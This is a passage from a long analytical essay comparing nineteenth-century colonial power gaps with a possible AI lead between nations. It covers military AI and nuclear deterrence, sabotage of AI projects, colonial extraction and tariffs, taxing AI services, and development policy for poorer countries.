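The fall over two centuries is large, although the drop between the last two periods amounts to only seven wars. Scholars disagree about the cause. It may be the spread of modern rifles and explosives, or nationalism, which made people more willing to die resisting foreign rule. Arreguin-Toft puts more weight on strategy. A strong army tends to win if its opponent meets it in open battle, as the Mahdists did at Omdurman, but guerrillas can avoid such battles until the stronger country tires of the war. MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that the wars themselves changed little, and that nineteenth-century colonial governments won more often because political conditions favoured them more.

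These explanations have different implications for an AI lead. If Western dominance ended because weapons spread, a country with far better weapons might restore that kind of dominance. If it ended because of politics, better weapons alone would not be enough.

The colonies also outlasted the conditions that had allowed Europeans to conquer them. Most of Africa remained under European rule until around 1960, more than sixty years after Adwa. A few decades of advantage can therefore produce much longer political control, especially if the conqueror disarms the population and recruits local soldiers.

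### How military AI compares

Weapons based on AI could improve much faster than muskets did. At Hoffman's rate of 1.5 percent a year, a musket's effectiveness would take about 47 years to double. If military AI doubled in effectiveness every six months, a country six months behind would be as disadvantaged as one with muskets 47 years out of date. No one has shown that fighting power rises this quickly, and scores on AI tests are a poor measure of it. If it did, a lag that seems trivial in commerce could be serious in war.

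How quickly other countries could catch up depends partly on what they would have to change. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out his adoption-capacity theory, arguing that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how far armed forces must reorganise to use it. Expensive weapons that fit existing routines favour rich countries that are already powerful. Newcomers can benefit when a weapon is cheap but requires new tactics and careers, because established forces resist the change. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation, and few navies have come close to matching the American carrier fleet.

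Many of the small attack drones used in Ukraine cost hundreds of dollars each. A pilot steers them by radio, but jamming can break the link. AI can guide the drone over the last part of its flight without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of about seven.

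This advantage has been hard to keep. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence examined a Russian drone that used AI to locate targets on its own and found that it ran on an American Nvidia computing module, despite export controls. Each side has often copied or countered the other's improvements within months, and the front line moved slowly throughout 2025. Ukraine has nonetheless gained from reorganising. It created a separate branch of its armed forces for unmanned systems in 2024, and its units tell manufacturers directly what works. Armies with long-established careers for pilots and tank officers may find reorganising harder, as Horowitz's theory predicts.

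The Ukrainian evidence also fits Hoffman's model. Russia and Ukraine are spending heavily on a contest that neither can easily win, and they learn from each other as they fight. The United States and China meet most of his conditions, but they are not at war. They have to learn from research, exercises and other countries' wars, so neither can be sure how its systems would perform against the other's.

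Cyber capability advanced sharply in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from general release. A government with sole use of such a model could enter rivals' networks and stay there after the flaws it had exploited became public. But the best open-weight models are only months behind on security tasks, and defenders can use the same tools to find and repair flaws. Countries with old software and few engineers will be slowest to make these repairs.

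Even a successful cyberattack may not decide a war. In February 2022, an hour before invading Ukraine, Russia disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used. Ukraine's forces kept fighting and soon had another satellite service.

The most powerful uses of military AI would be much harder to copy than drones or hacking tools. A system that directed thousands of aircraft, ships and robots at once would need vast amounts of compute, sensors in many places, and factories to replace losses. Commanders would also have to trust it with decisions they now make themselves. Horowitz's theory implies that few countries could adopt such a system, so a leader might keep its advantage for years even if everyone knew how the software worked. The advantage would be largest if AI had already made the leader's economy many times bigger than its rivals'.

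### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would produce conquests like those of the nineteenth century. China had no means of hurting Britain at home in 1840, but today nine countries have nuclear weapons, including the two leaders in AI. A nuclear-armed country can lose every conventional battle and still destroy its opponent's cities. This threat works only if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, an ability strategists call second-strike capability. Countries protect their missiles by hiding them in submarines, moving them on trucks or putting them in hardened silos.

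Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that technology was weakening all these protections. More accurate missiles can destroy silos, while better sensors can find mobile launchers. AI could weaken them further by searching satellite images continuously, picking out faint submarine noises and combining clues that human analysts would miss. It might also help defences intercept the few missiles that survived, or disrupt the communications a government uses to order retaliation.

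In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani reply that an attacker would need to be nearly certain of preventing retaliation, and that AI is unlikely to provide that certainty. Suppose a country has ten missile submarines at sea, and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of finding and sinking each one independently. The chance of destroying all ten is about 35 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would require a 99.9 percent chance against each submarine. Missile defence has the same problem. If 20 warheads survive the first strike and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of intercepting each one, the chance of stopping them all is about 12 percent.

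These calculations assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may be wrong. A breakthrough in detection could expose all ten submarines at once, and a single countermeasure could hide them all again. The attacker could not test the whole plan in advance, so it might not know whether the submarines were exposed or hidden until it had attacked.

Physics also limits what better software can do. Seawater blocks light and most radio waves within a short distance, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern submarines are very quiet. If each sensor could hear a submarine five kilometres away, covering five million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 60,000 sensors. AI that doubled the range would reduce the number to about 16,000, which a leading country with automated factories might be able to build. But AI can't recover a signal that never reaches the sensor,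 and submarines can use decoys or artificial noise. Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could make deception easier as well as detection.

Countries that fear losing their second-strike capability can also build more warheads, spread them out or prepare to launch as soon as they detect an attack. All of these are much easier than locating every enemy missile, so a weaker rival's deterrent may survive. But launching on warning raises the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

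Nuclear weapons don't protect a country from every kind of pressure. Russia's arsenal did not stop Ukraine from smuggling drones into Russia in June 2025 and destroying bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A government also wouldn't plausibly start a nuclear war because another had cut off its access to AI models or taken over its export markets. Deterrence makes the invasion of a nuclear power very unlikely, but a country that leads in AI could still gain great influence without provoking nuclear retaliation.

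### Whether rivals would attack a leader before it was too late

A country about to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, builds on this idea. It argues that if one state tried to gain sole control of AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project, because they would fear both that state's power and the chance that it would lose control of the AI.

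Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a situation in which rivals would sabotage any government's attempt at an AI monopoly. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A rival might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly sabotage power supplies or data centres, and finally bomb them. If every government expected this, none would try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat already exists, and propose to make deterrence more stable by building data centres away from cities, stating clearly what would provoke an attack, and allowing some inspection.

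Sabotage could erase a lead without permanently destroying the leader's programme. If the leader were four months ahead, an attack that delayed it by four months would be enough. Large data centres are easy to see from space and depend on power lines and cooling equipment that would take a long time to replace.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments may be unable to tell how close another country is to a dangerous breakthrough. A better training method may be harder to detect from abroad than a missile test, because only a few researchers may know about it. A decisive advance based on such a method might not need an unusually large data centre, and the leading country could keep copies of its model at several sites. A government that misread the evidence might attack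 a harmless project or wait too long.

The threat may also be hard to believe. Bombing an American or Chinese data centre would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and the attacker would have to decide that an uncertain future danger was worse than immediate retaliation. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is an unmistakable event that calls for an immediate response, whereas AI improves gradually, so a rival can keep putting off the decision to strike.

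Past attempts to stop nuclear programmes support the critics. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons when it was attacked. The American government did not attack the Soviet Union's programme before 1949, and it considered attacking China's before the first Chinese nuclear test in 1964 but decided against it.

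Covert sabotage between nuclear powers is much more plausible than bombing, since the attacker can deny it and the victim can choose to ignore it. Sabotage might slow the leading country but probably could not stop one that expected it. Judging by history, preventive attacks are also more likely to target a weaker country trying to catch up, which would help preserve the lead.

### What protects everyone else

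Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally committed to using them on their behalf. Their legal protection is the United Nations Charter, which forbids states from taking territory by force. Such conquests have been much rarer since 1945, but Russia has still seized territory from Ukraine. In 1994, Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain.

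Cheap weapons offer more direct protection. Ukraine had almost no navy left after the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, yet its missiles and sea drones sank several Russian warships and forced most of the Black Sea Fleet to leave its main base in Crimea. A country with such weapons might deter an invader without matching its whole arsenal. But it would need its own stocks and factories, because a supplier could refuse to sell more during a war. Those weapons would also have to work against the AI leader's defences, and very rapid progress in AI could make old stocks useless within a year or two.

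Occupation has been the hardest task for strong countries since 1945. The United States overthrew Afghanistan's Taliban government within weeks in 2001, then fought the Taliban for twenty years without preventing their return to power. AI might make occupation easier. Drones could patrol without risking soldiers' lives, and automated surveillance could track more people than any human police force could. With fewer casualties, voters at home would have less reason to demand withdrawal.

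AI might also reduce an occupier's need for local help, which European empires relied on heavily. In 1900 about a thousand senior officials, nearly all British, governed almost 300 million people in India, with Indian clerks, police and soldiers doing most of the work. These Indians could demand concessions or refuse to cooperate, and nationalists eventually used that power. An occupier with AI translators, analysts and armed robots would have less to fear from a strike or a mutiny. But robots still need fuel, repairs and secure bases, and insurgents can buy drones too, so it is uncertain which side would gain more.

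Rivalry between great powers may protect weaker countries better than any weapon they could build themselves. Siam, now Thailand, avoided colonisation partly because Britain and France each preferred an independent buffer to a shared border, although it had to give up territory to both. A small country today could buy arms and AI from China if the United States threatened it, or from the United States if China did. That choice would disappear if one country pulled far ahead, or if the two leaders agreed to divide the world between them, as European governments did with much of Africa after 1884.

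## Whether the leaders would take from the rest or block their rise

Politicians who supported the division of Africa often promised that colonies would be profitable. Economic historians have spent decades checking that promise, and have had to separate how much extraction enriched the colonising countries from how much it held back the countries they took from. The two can be very different, because extraction can do more economic damage to the colonised country than it brings in for the coloniser.

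### Land, cotton and coal

Pomeranz argues that colonies mattered to Britain mainly because they made up for its shortage of land. Before industrialization, food, cloth, fuel and building materials came almost entirely from fields and forests, so a crowded country had little room to grow. Imports of cotton, sugar and timber eased this limit. Pomeranz measured the relief in "ghost acres", the land Britain would have needed to produce substitutes at home.

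He estimated that replacing American cotton with wool would have taken more than 23 million acres of sheep pasture around 1830. Sugar and timber brought the total to between 25 and 30 million acres. He also cited an estimate that Britain would have needed 15 million acres of forest to match the energy in the coal it burned around 1815. On these figures, the Americas relieved Britain's shortage of land more than coal did.

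But the comparison mixes dates, as Theodoridis, Warde and Kander (2018) point out in *Trade and overcoming land constraints in British industrialization*. British coal consumption nearly doubled between 1815 and 1830, so by 1830 coal was saving close to 30 million acres, and the Americas were no longer saving more land than coal. The choice of wool as the substitute for cotton matters even more, because a ton of wool takes about twenty times as much land as a ton of cotton. Pomeranz himself estimated that growing enough flax to replace the cotton with linen would have taken only about half a million acres, but he thought flax required too much labour and exhausted the soil too quickly to be a realistic substitute.

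Theodoridis and colleagues made a fuller count for four separate years between 1832 and 1907. For crops, they used the land that farmers abroad actually cultivated instead of hypothetical sheep pasture. They also counted Britain's exports, treating coal and iron smelted with it as exports of woodland because the buyers didn't have to grow the equivalent firewood. On this measure, Britain exported more land than it imported except in the early nineteenth century. Even then, the North American import that used the most land was potash, which settlers made from the ashes of trees they had cleared and British manufacturers used to bleach cloth and make glass. Coal generally added more to Britain's resources than overseas land did.

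These results weaken the idea that Britain simply lived off other people's land, but they don't show that the exchange was fair. An acre of cotton counts the same whether a free farmer or an enslaved worker picked it, and Theodoridis and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about exploitation from figures that leave out labour and capital.

### Profits from colonial trade and slavery

In *European Economic Development*, O'Brien (1982) argued that three centuries of trade with a poorer "periphery" in Asia, Africa and the Americas was too small to explain much of Europe's growth, as some historians had claimed it did. He estimated that western Europe sold perhaps less than 1 percent of its output to the periphery in the 1780s. Britain was more involved than most, so he also estimated roughly the most it could have lost without the trade. Even if the trade was very profitable and merchants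 reinvested 30 percent of their profits, British investment would have been no more than 7 percent lower.

But the trade was growing fast. Europe bought 82 percent of England's exports in 1700 but 21 percent in 1797–98, while the share going to North America and the West Indies rose from 11 to 57 percent. War with France made the shift larger than it would otherwise have been, but colonial customers clearly mattered to exporters. O'Brien's method also understates the importance of goods that had no good substitute. Raw cotton was a small part of national spending, yet Lancashire's mills would have stopped without it.

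Slavery provides better evidence because historians can trace where the money went. British ships carried more than 2.5 million enslaved Africans across the Atlantic between 1701 and 1807. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it compensated the slaveholders and kept records of their claims. *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (Heblich, Redding and Voth, 2023) uses these records to map wealth from slaveholding across 849 areas of Britain and compare it with local industry.

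A simple comparison could mislead, since prosperous places might have invested in both plantations and mills. Heblich and colleagues looked for differences in slave wealth that came from luck. Bad weather made some Atlantic crossings longer, and on long voyages water ran out, disease spread and more of the captives died. Traders who lost money this way were less likely to stay in the business. The economists used family trees to link traders to their ancestral districts. Districts whose traders had been luckier held more slave wealth in 1833 and were also more industrial. Doubling the value of slave claims went with 62 percent more cotton mills in 1839. The effect was much weaker in districts that traders' families had come from but where nobody held slaves in 1833. This supports the view that slave wealth, rather than a local taste for risk, made the difference.

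The economists then used a model to estimate how much poorer Britain would have been in 1833 without slavery. They found that slave wealth had raised national income by 3.5 percent, equal to more than a decade of growth at the pace of the time. Different assumptions give 1 to 4 percent. The gains went mostly to a few people and places:

| Effect of slavery investments | Change (percent) |
|---|---|
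| Britain's total income | +3.5 |
| Income of capital owners | +11.1 |
| Income of landowners | −0.9 |
| Total income in the most involved areas | +40.7 |
| Total income in the least involved areas | −1.6 |

The least involved areas lost slightly because workers and investment moved to the more involved ones. Heblich and colleagues held the prices of goods constant, so their estimate leaves out any benefit Britain got from cheap cotton that enslaved people grew.

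A gain of 3.5 percent is large for a single source of wealth but small compared with later growth, which more than doubled British income per person between 1820 and 1900. Slavery probably made Britain industrialize sooner and helped concentrate industry around Liverpool and Manchester. The case that Britain would not have industrialized without slavery is much weaker.

Later colonies contributed even less. *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas* (O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, 1998) accepts that by 1815 four centuries of expansion had left Europe richer and more industrial than it would otherwise have been. American silver paid for most of what Europeans bought in Asia. But Spain and Portugal, which took the silver, industrialized late. The paper argues that after Britain adopted free trade in 1846, empires were "at best economically irrelevant"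 to Europe's long-run growth, because countries could buy the same goods without ruling the people who produced them. Losing their colonies would hardly have affected Germany, Italy or Belgium.

Ruling India gave Britain military power, an important benefit that national income doesn't measure. Indian taxpayers supported a large army that Britain also used in China, Africa and the Middle East. Without India, Britain would have been almost as rich but much less powerful.

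### What happened to industry in India

India once sold cotton cloth to much of the world, but by the late 1870s it was importing more than half of the cloth it wore. Clingingsmith and Williamson trace the industry's early losses to the Mughal collapse. Cheap factory cloth caused most of the later losses. Hand spinners suffered first, because machines had cut the cost of yarn more than the cost of weaving. Many weavers survived by switching to imported yarn. The historian Amiya Bagchi estimated that the share of the population that depended on industry in one part of Bihar, in eastern India, fell from about a fifth around 1810 to about a twelfth in 1901. The early figure depends on how one counts women who spun part-time at home, so the true fall may have been smaller.

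Machines gave British cloth its cost advantage, but British rule determined how India could respond. In 1813 Indian calico faced duties of about 85 percent in Britain, while British cloth entered Bengal at 2.5 percent. In 1882 the colonial government abolished nearly all of India's import duties. It restored a duty on cotton goods in the 1890s because it needed the revenue, but Lancashire's manufacturers objected that this would help their Indian competitors. The government then put an equal tax on cloth from Indian mills.

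Tariffs matter most to a new industry whose costs are still falling with experience. Suppose imported cloth sells for 10 rupees and a new local mill needs 13 to cover its costs. A 30 percent tariff would keep the mill in business, and if experience then brought its costs down to 9 rupees, the country would no longer need the tariff. With a 5 percent tariff, the mill would close before it gained that experience. Critics usually object that many protected industries never get cheaper, so their customers keep paying 13 rupees.

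Indian mills grew without much protection. After the First World War, Britain let India set its own tariffs, and by the 1930s domestic producers had won back most of the home market. That recovery suggests colonial tariff policy had held back Indian industry a good deal, though probably later in the nineteenth century. No plausible tariff in 1820 would have kept millions of hand spinners in work for long.

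### Treaty tariffs and Egypt's factories

Countries that Europeans never fully colonised also lost control of their tariffs. The Ottoman Empire agreed in 1838 to charge British imports 5 percent in total. China accepted a similar rate after the First Opium War, Siam accepted 3 percent in 1855, and Japan 5 percent in 1866. China didn't regain control of its tariffs until around 1930. The United States, by contrast, protected its cotton mills with high tariffs from 1816 and became the world's largest manufacturer.

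Japan's experience weakens the argument that the treaties prevented industrialization. It industrialized while the 5 percent limit was in force and regained full control of its tariffs only in 1911. Its government used other methods, including building model factories, paying foreign experts and buying from Japanese suppliers. Low tariffs were a handicap, but a state with enough capacity could work around them.

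Egypt was the most ambitious industrializer that Europeans stopped. Muhammad Ali, who governed it for the Ottoman sultan from 1805, made farmers sell their cotton to the state at low fixed prices and exported it at a profit. He spent the money on a modern army and on factories to supply it. By the mid-1830s Egypt had about 400,000 cotton spindles, according to the historian Jean Batou, which put it among the leading countries in spindles per person.

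The Ottoman treaty of 1838 capped tariffs and banned state monopolies, the main source of income for Egypt's ruler, Muhammad Ali. He could ignore the treaty while his army was winning, and in 1839 he defeated the sultan's forces in Syria. Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia then intervened, and British ships bombarded his fortress at Acre. In 1841 he accepted a limit of 18,000 soldiers in return for his family's right to govern Egypt. His factories lost much of their protected market and much of the demand from the army, their largest customer, and most had closed by the end of the 1840s.

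Egypt's factories were already in trouble before the treaty took effect, and some mills were idle. Egypt had little fuel, so oxen turned many of the machines, and conscripted workers had no reason to take care of the equipment. Foreign pressure made recovery less likely, but historians can't know whether Egyptian industry would have become efficient without it.

A country could also lose industry without coercion. For much of the nineteenth century, the prices of raw materials rose relative to manufactured goods. Farmers and mine owners in poor countries earned more, so labour and money moved out of workshops. By the time the trend reversed, between the 1870s and the First World War, these countries had specialised in products whose prices were falling and unstable. This happened in independent Latin American states as well as in colonies. For such reasons, O'Brien (2004), in *Colonies in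 a Globalizing Economy 1815-1948*, doubts that colonial rule widely prevented poorer countries from catching up through trade. Colonial governments could still do harm in other ways, especially through the laws and officials they left behind.

### Institutions after independence

*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson, is the best-known argument that colonial rule had lasting effects. Europeans who could settle safely, as in New Zealand, demanded courts and property rights like those at home. Where tropical diseases killed settlers, a few officials ran a government designed to collect minerals, crops and taxes. After independence, new rulers often kept that system because it now served them.

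To test this, the three economists compared the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in 64 former colonies with how well those countries protected investors from confiscation in the late twentieth century. Those with higher death rates had weaker protection and lower incomes. If past disease affects income today only through institutions, the comparison measures their effect. By this estimate, giving Nigeria institutions as good as Chile's could eventually raise its income as much as sevenfold.

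The main criticism is of the death rates. David Albouy (2012) found that 36 of the 64 countries had rates taken from elsewhere, and that some rates came from soldiers on campaign, who died far more often than soldiers in barracks. After he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was too weak to support firm conclusions. Acemoglu and his co-authors replied that the result holds if one limits the influence of the most extreme death rates. Others object that settlers brought education as well as laws, and the data can't easily separate their effects.

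A narrower study by Melissa Dell (2010) avoids most of these difficulties. From 1573 to 1812, Spain forced villages in part of the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the boundary of this system with districts just outside it. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25 percent less, and their districts had fewer roads. Extraction can therefore leave people poorer long after it stops, but a comparison of neighbouring districts can't show how much of the gap between countries is due to extraction.

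### What an AI leader might want from other countries

Industrial Britain needed cotton, food, places to invest and customers. An AI leader's list would overlap with Britain's only in part.

Minerals are the most familiar thing the leaders might take. Data centres and power lines use a great deal of copper, and robots need batteries and magnets. If the leaders built robots by the billion, demand for metals could grow enormously. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt, which many batteries contain. Such deposits may give a country bargaining power, but nineteenth-century experience suggests they may equally attract foreign companies that bribe a few officials and leave little else behind.

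Energy and building sites matter because data centres need a lot of power and many rich regions are short of it. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts, as much as several large power stations produce. A host country earns money from rent and electricity sales but gains few permanent jobs. Unlike a mine, a data centre can go almost anywhere with power and a good connection, so countries have to compete to host one.

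Poorer countries also supply data and the workers who sort it. *The Hidden Costs of AI* (Winsta, 2025) reports that the researchers Timnit Gebru and Abeba Birhane have called this "AI colonialism", because richer countries keep most of the benefits. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had paid an outsourcing company 12.50 dollars an hour for Kenyan workers to label descriptions of violence and abuse, and that the workers took home between 1.32 and 2 dollars an hour. Unlike in the Andean mines, nobody forced them to accept the work, but they had few better choices. Models now do much of the simpler labelling, so this work could disappear before wages improve.

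Finally, an AI company wants as many paying customers as possible, because it spends heavily to train a model and relatively little to serve each additional customer. That gives it a reason to want other countries to be prosperous. Britain's manufacturers had the same interest but still opposed tariffs that might have made India more prosperous in the long run.

### Who gets the money when a poor country buys AI

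Suppose an insurance company in a poor country pays its clerks 1 million dollars a year, and the government taxes their wages at 20 percent. The company replaces the clerks with a foreign AI service that costs 400,000 dollars. Its profit rises by 600,000 dollars, which the government taxes at 30 percent. The last column shows the result if the clerks had worked for a foreign insurer instead.

| Dollars a year | Clerks | AI, local insurer | AI, foreign insurer |
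|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay after tax | 800,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Local company's extra profit after tax | 0 | 420,000 | 0 |
| Local government's revenue | 200,000 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Money that leaves or never arrives | 0 | 400,000 | 1,000,000 |

If the insurer is local, the government loses little, and the main change is that money moves from clerks to shareholders and the AI company. Competition might make the insurer pass the savings on to customers, who would gain, but the government would then lose the tax on those profits. If the insurer is foreign, the country loses all the money that went to the clerks unless they find other work.

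The AI company's own profit is hard for the buyer's government to tax. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has something like an office or factory there, and a company can sell access to a chatbot without one. If the company makes 150,000 dollars on the contract and reports it in the United States, it owes 31,500 dollars in federal tax at the 21 percent rate, and the buyer's government gets none of it. The U.S. government may not collect that tax either, because technology companies often transfer ownership of their software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay the subsidiary to use it, which moves the profit there.

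### Taxing AI where people use it

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a "token tax" to deal with this. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies commonly charge customers by the number of tokens a model reads and writes. With a 10 percent tax, the company would owe 10 cents on every dollar it billed. The money would go to the customer's country, wherever the data centre or the company's headquarters are.

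Companies would have a reason to report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues would require the cloud providers that run the models to check the count against their own records. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, much as Norway uses official prices to tax oil. As a last resort, inspectors would examine how the model produced its answers. The researchers acknowledge that the first two methods don't yet work reliably. Many models write long hidden reasoning before they answer, which outsiders can't easily count.

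The proposal would raise less for poor countries than it appears to. It exempts purchases by businesses, to avoid discouraging investment, so the local insurer in the example would pay nothing. The tax wouldn't reach the foreign insurer either, because that insurer would use AI in its own country. Only individual customers would pay. If 2.5 million people in a country of 50 million each spent 60 dollars a year on AI, a 10 percent tax would raise 15 million dollars, or 30 cents per inhabitant. It would raise more if people came to spend much of their income on AI.

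A tax could also slow adoption in the countries that most need to speed it up, since companies would probably pass on the cost. Large customers could avoid it by running open-weight models on their own machines. A small country also can't easily order a cloud provider in Virginia to open its records. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together in groups, because a large market is harder to refuse or threaten.

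They have good reason to expect threats. The United States has repeatedly threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies. Canada cancelled a 3 percent tax on digital companies' revenue in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. India had dropped its 6 percent levy on online advertising that April. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia promised not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. Britain, however, kept its 2 percent tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

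### Whether buying AI amounts to colonialism

Most sales of AI aren't extraction in the way India's payments to Britain were, though critics who speak of digital colonialism often point to the money flowing abroad. A company that pays $400,000 for an AI service that saves it $1 million gains from the deal and could have refused it. Indian taxes covered British officials' pensions and the costs of the India Office in London, whether Indians wanted these things or not. Angus Maddison estimated that such transfers cost India about 1 percent of its national income a year.

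Malaysia's promise on digital taxes is a closer parallel to the treaty tariffs of the nineteenth century, in which a stronger country limited how a weaker one could tax foreign business. The pressure on Malaysia came from tariffs instead of gunboats, and it got something in return. A digital tax is also a much smaller part of economic policy than the whole customs system. But a country that can't tax, regulate or favour its own firms over foreign AI suppliers has lost some of the methods that earlier industrializers used to catch up.

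Governments have also tried to block rivals directly. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly for military reasons. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited how many of these chips about 120 other countries could buy, including India, Poland and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply. American chip makers had opposed the rule because it would have cost them sales. Any leading country faces this conflict between companies that want rich customers everywhere and security officials who worry about what those customers might build.

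In the nineteenth century, commercial interests often outweighed fears of strengthening a future rival. British investors financed American railways and British shipyards built warships for Japan's navy, although both countries later became Britain's rivals. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power within a few years might be less willing to allow such deals.

### If the leaders needed almost nothing

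All of this assumes that the leaders still want something from other countries. If AI and robots could do nearly all work, a leading country would have little use for foreign workers. It might also find substitutes for scarce materials, recycle metals and build enough power stations at home. Foreign customers would matter less because most of the world's purchasing power would be in the leading economies.

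Indigo shows how such a change can affect poor producers. In the nineteenth century, European planters in Bengal and Bihar forced peasants to grow this blue dye plant on part of their land at low prices. The German company BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897. World production of the natural dye, most of it Indian, fell from about 19,000 tons that year to 1,000 by 1914. Planters no longer had much reason to make peasants grow indigo, but in the Champaran district of Bihar they demanded higher rents or cash payments to release tenants from the obligation, until Mohandas Gandhi led a campaign against them in 1917. India also lost most of its income from the crop, and Indian growers had nothing they could withhold from BASF to make it stop.

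The same thing could happen to a whole country's bargaining position. Suppose trade between a leader and a small country is worth 10 billion dollars a year to the leader and 20 billion to the small country. The leader can threaten to stop trading, but stopping would cost it 10 billion a year. If it learns to make everything it used to import, and no longer needs the small country's customers, stopping would cost it nothing, while the small country would still lose 20 billion. The leader would have less to demand, but the small country would be less able to refuse demands such as a military base, a vote at the United Nations or a promise not to deal with a rival.

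A leader that became enormously rich could also afford to be generous. If the American economy grew to ten times its present size, half a percent of its output would exceed the combined national income of today's low-income countries. But it might not choose to give that much. The United States closed its main foreign aid agency in 2025, when it was richer than it had ever been.

Weaker countries would also not be safe just because they had little worth taking. If O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura are right, Germany, Italy and Belgium gained almost nothing economically from the African colonies they seized in the late nineteenth century. These countries wanted prestige, hoped for profits that mostly never came, and feared that someone else would take the land first. Countries that lead in AI could want control of a strait, a mineral deposit or a launch site near the equator for similar reasons,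 even if they never needed to use it.

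## What developing countries could do to avoid being locked out

### What worked for late industrializers

Most countries that caught up with Britain in the nineteenth century used the same four policies, which Robert Allen calls the standard model of development. Governments created a national market by abolishing internal tolls and building railways. They put tariffs on imports so that new factories could survive British competition. They promoted banks to stabilize the currency and lend to industry, and they sent most children to school. According to a review of Allen's work from the French economic institute OFCE, Western Europe and North America carried out this programme successfully, while other countries had less success.

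The policies supported one another. A factory needed customers beyond its own district, protection from imports while its staff gained experience, money for machines, and workers who could read instructions. Mexico adopted only part of the programme. Under Porfirio Díaz, who ruled for most of 1876 to 1911, the government built railways, raised tariffs and encouraged banks, but fewer than a third of adults could read by the end of his rule. Mexican mills grew but still relied on foreign machines and technicians.

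By the middle of the twentieth century, the standard model was no longer enough. Engineers in rich countries had kept designing machines for places where labour was expensive, so each new factory needed more capital per worker and had to sell more to cover its costs. A tariff could reserve the home market for local firms, but it couldn't make that market large enough for such factories. In the 1960s, an efficient car assembly plant made about 200,000 vehicles a year. Argentina, which protected its car industry with high tariffs, made about 195,000 in 1965, split among more than a dozen companies, and its cars cost far more than imported ones would have.

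### How South Korea and Taiwan tied protection to exports

South Korea and Taiwan also protected their industries, but they required firms to export in return. From the 1960s, Korean officials set export targets for products and companies, and President Park Chung-hee reviewed the results at monthly meetings. In the late 1960s, a firm with foreign orders could borrow at around 6 percent, while ordinary bank loans cost more than 20 percent. A firm that missed its targets risked losing the cheap credit. Korean exports rose from 55 million dollars in 1962 to 10 billion in 1977.

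Exporting solved the problem of scale, since a Korean shipyard could sell to the whole world. It also gave officials information that was hard to fake. A minister can't easily tell whether a protected company is learning or just overcharging customers who can't buy elsewhere, but foreign buyers had no reason to accept bad Korean steel. Firms could still cheat a little by selling abroad at a loss and recovering the money at home. In 1979 Hyundai reportedly sold its Pony car abroad for about 2,200 dollars, though it cost 3,700 to make and sold for 5,000 in Korea. Even so, Hyundai had to build a car that foreigners would buy at some price.

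Taiwan relied more on small firms and public laboratories. In 1976 a public research institute licensed chip-making technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The institute later helped found several companies, including TSMC in 1987. The government held nearly half of TSMC's shares. TSMC made chips only for other companies, many of them foreign, so it too depended on exports.

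Economists long disputed whether such policies caused the growth or just accompanied it. Nathan Lane compared the heavy industries that South Korea favoured from 1973 to 1979 with other industries, and found that the favoured ones grew faster and kept their advantage after the programme ended. The programme also left debts and idle factories. Both countries also had help that few poor countries can expect now, including American aid and the access to the American market that the United States gave its Cold War allies.

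### What still holds for AI

Of the policies countries used to industrialize, schooling and a unified home market carry over to AI best. A company that makes software for clinics can sell it across a country only if the clinics keep compatible records and can pay online, so common digital systems now help unify the market, as railways did. Tariffs carry over worst, because customs officers can't inspect a chatbot's answers. To protect a local developer, a government has to block foreign services or make its own offices buy local ones, which leaves users of the protected product with a worse tool.

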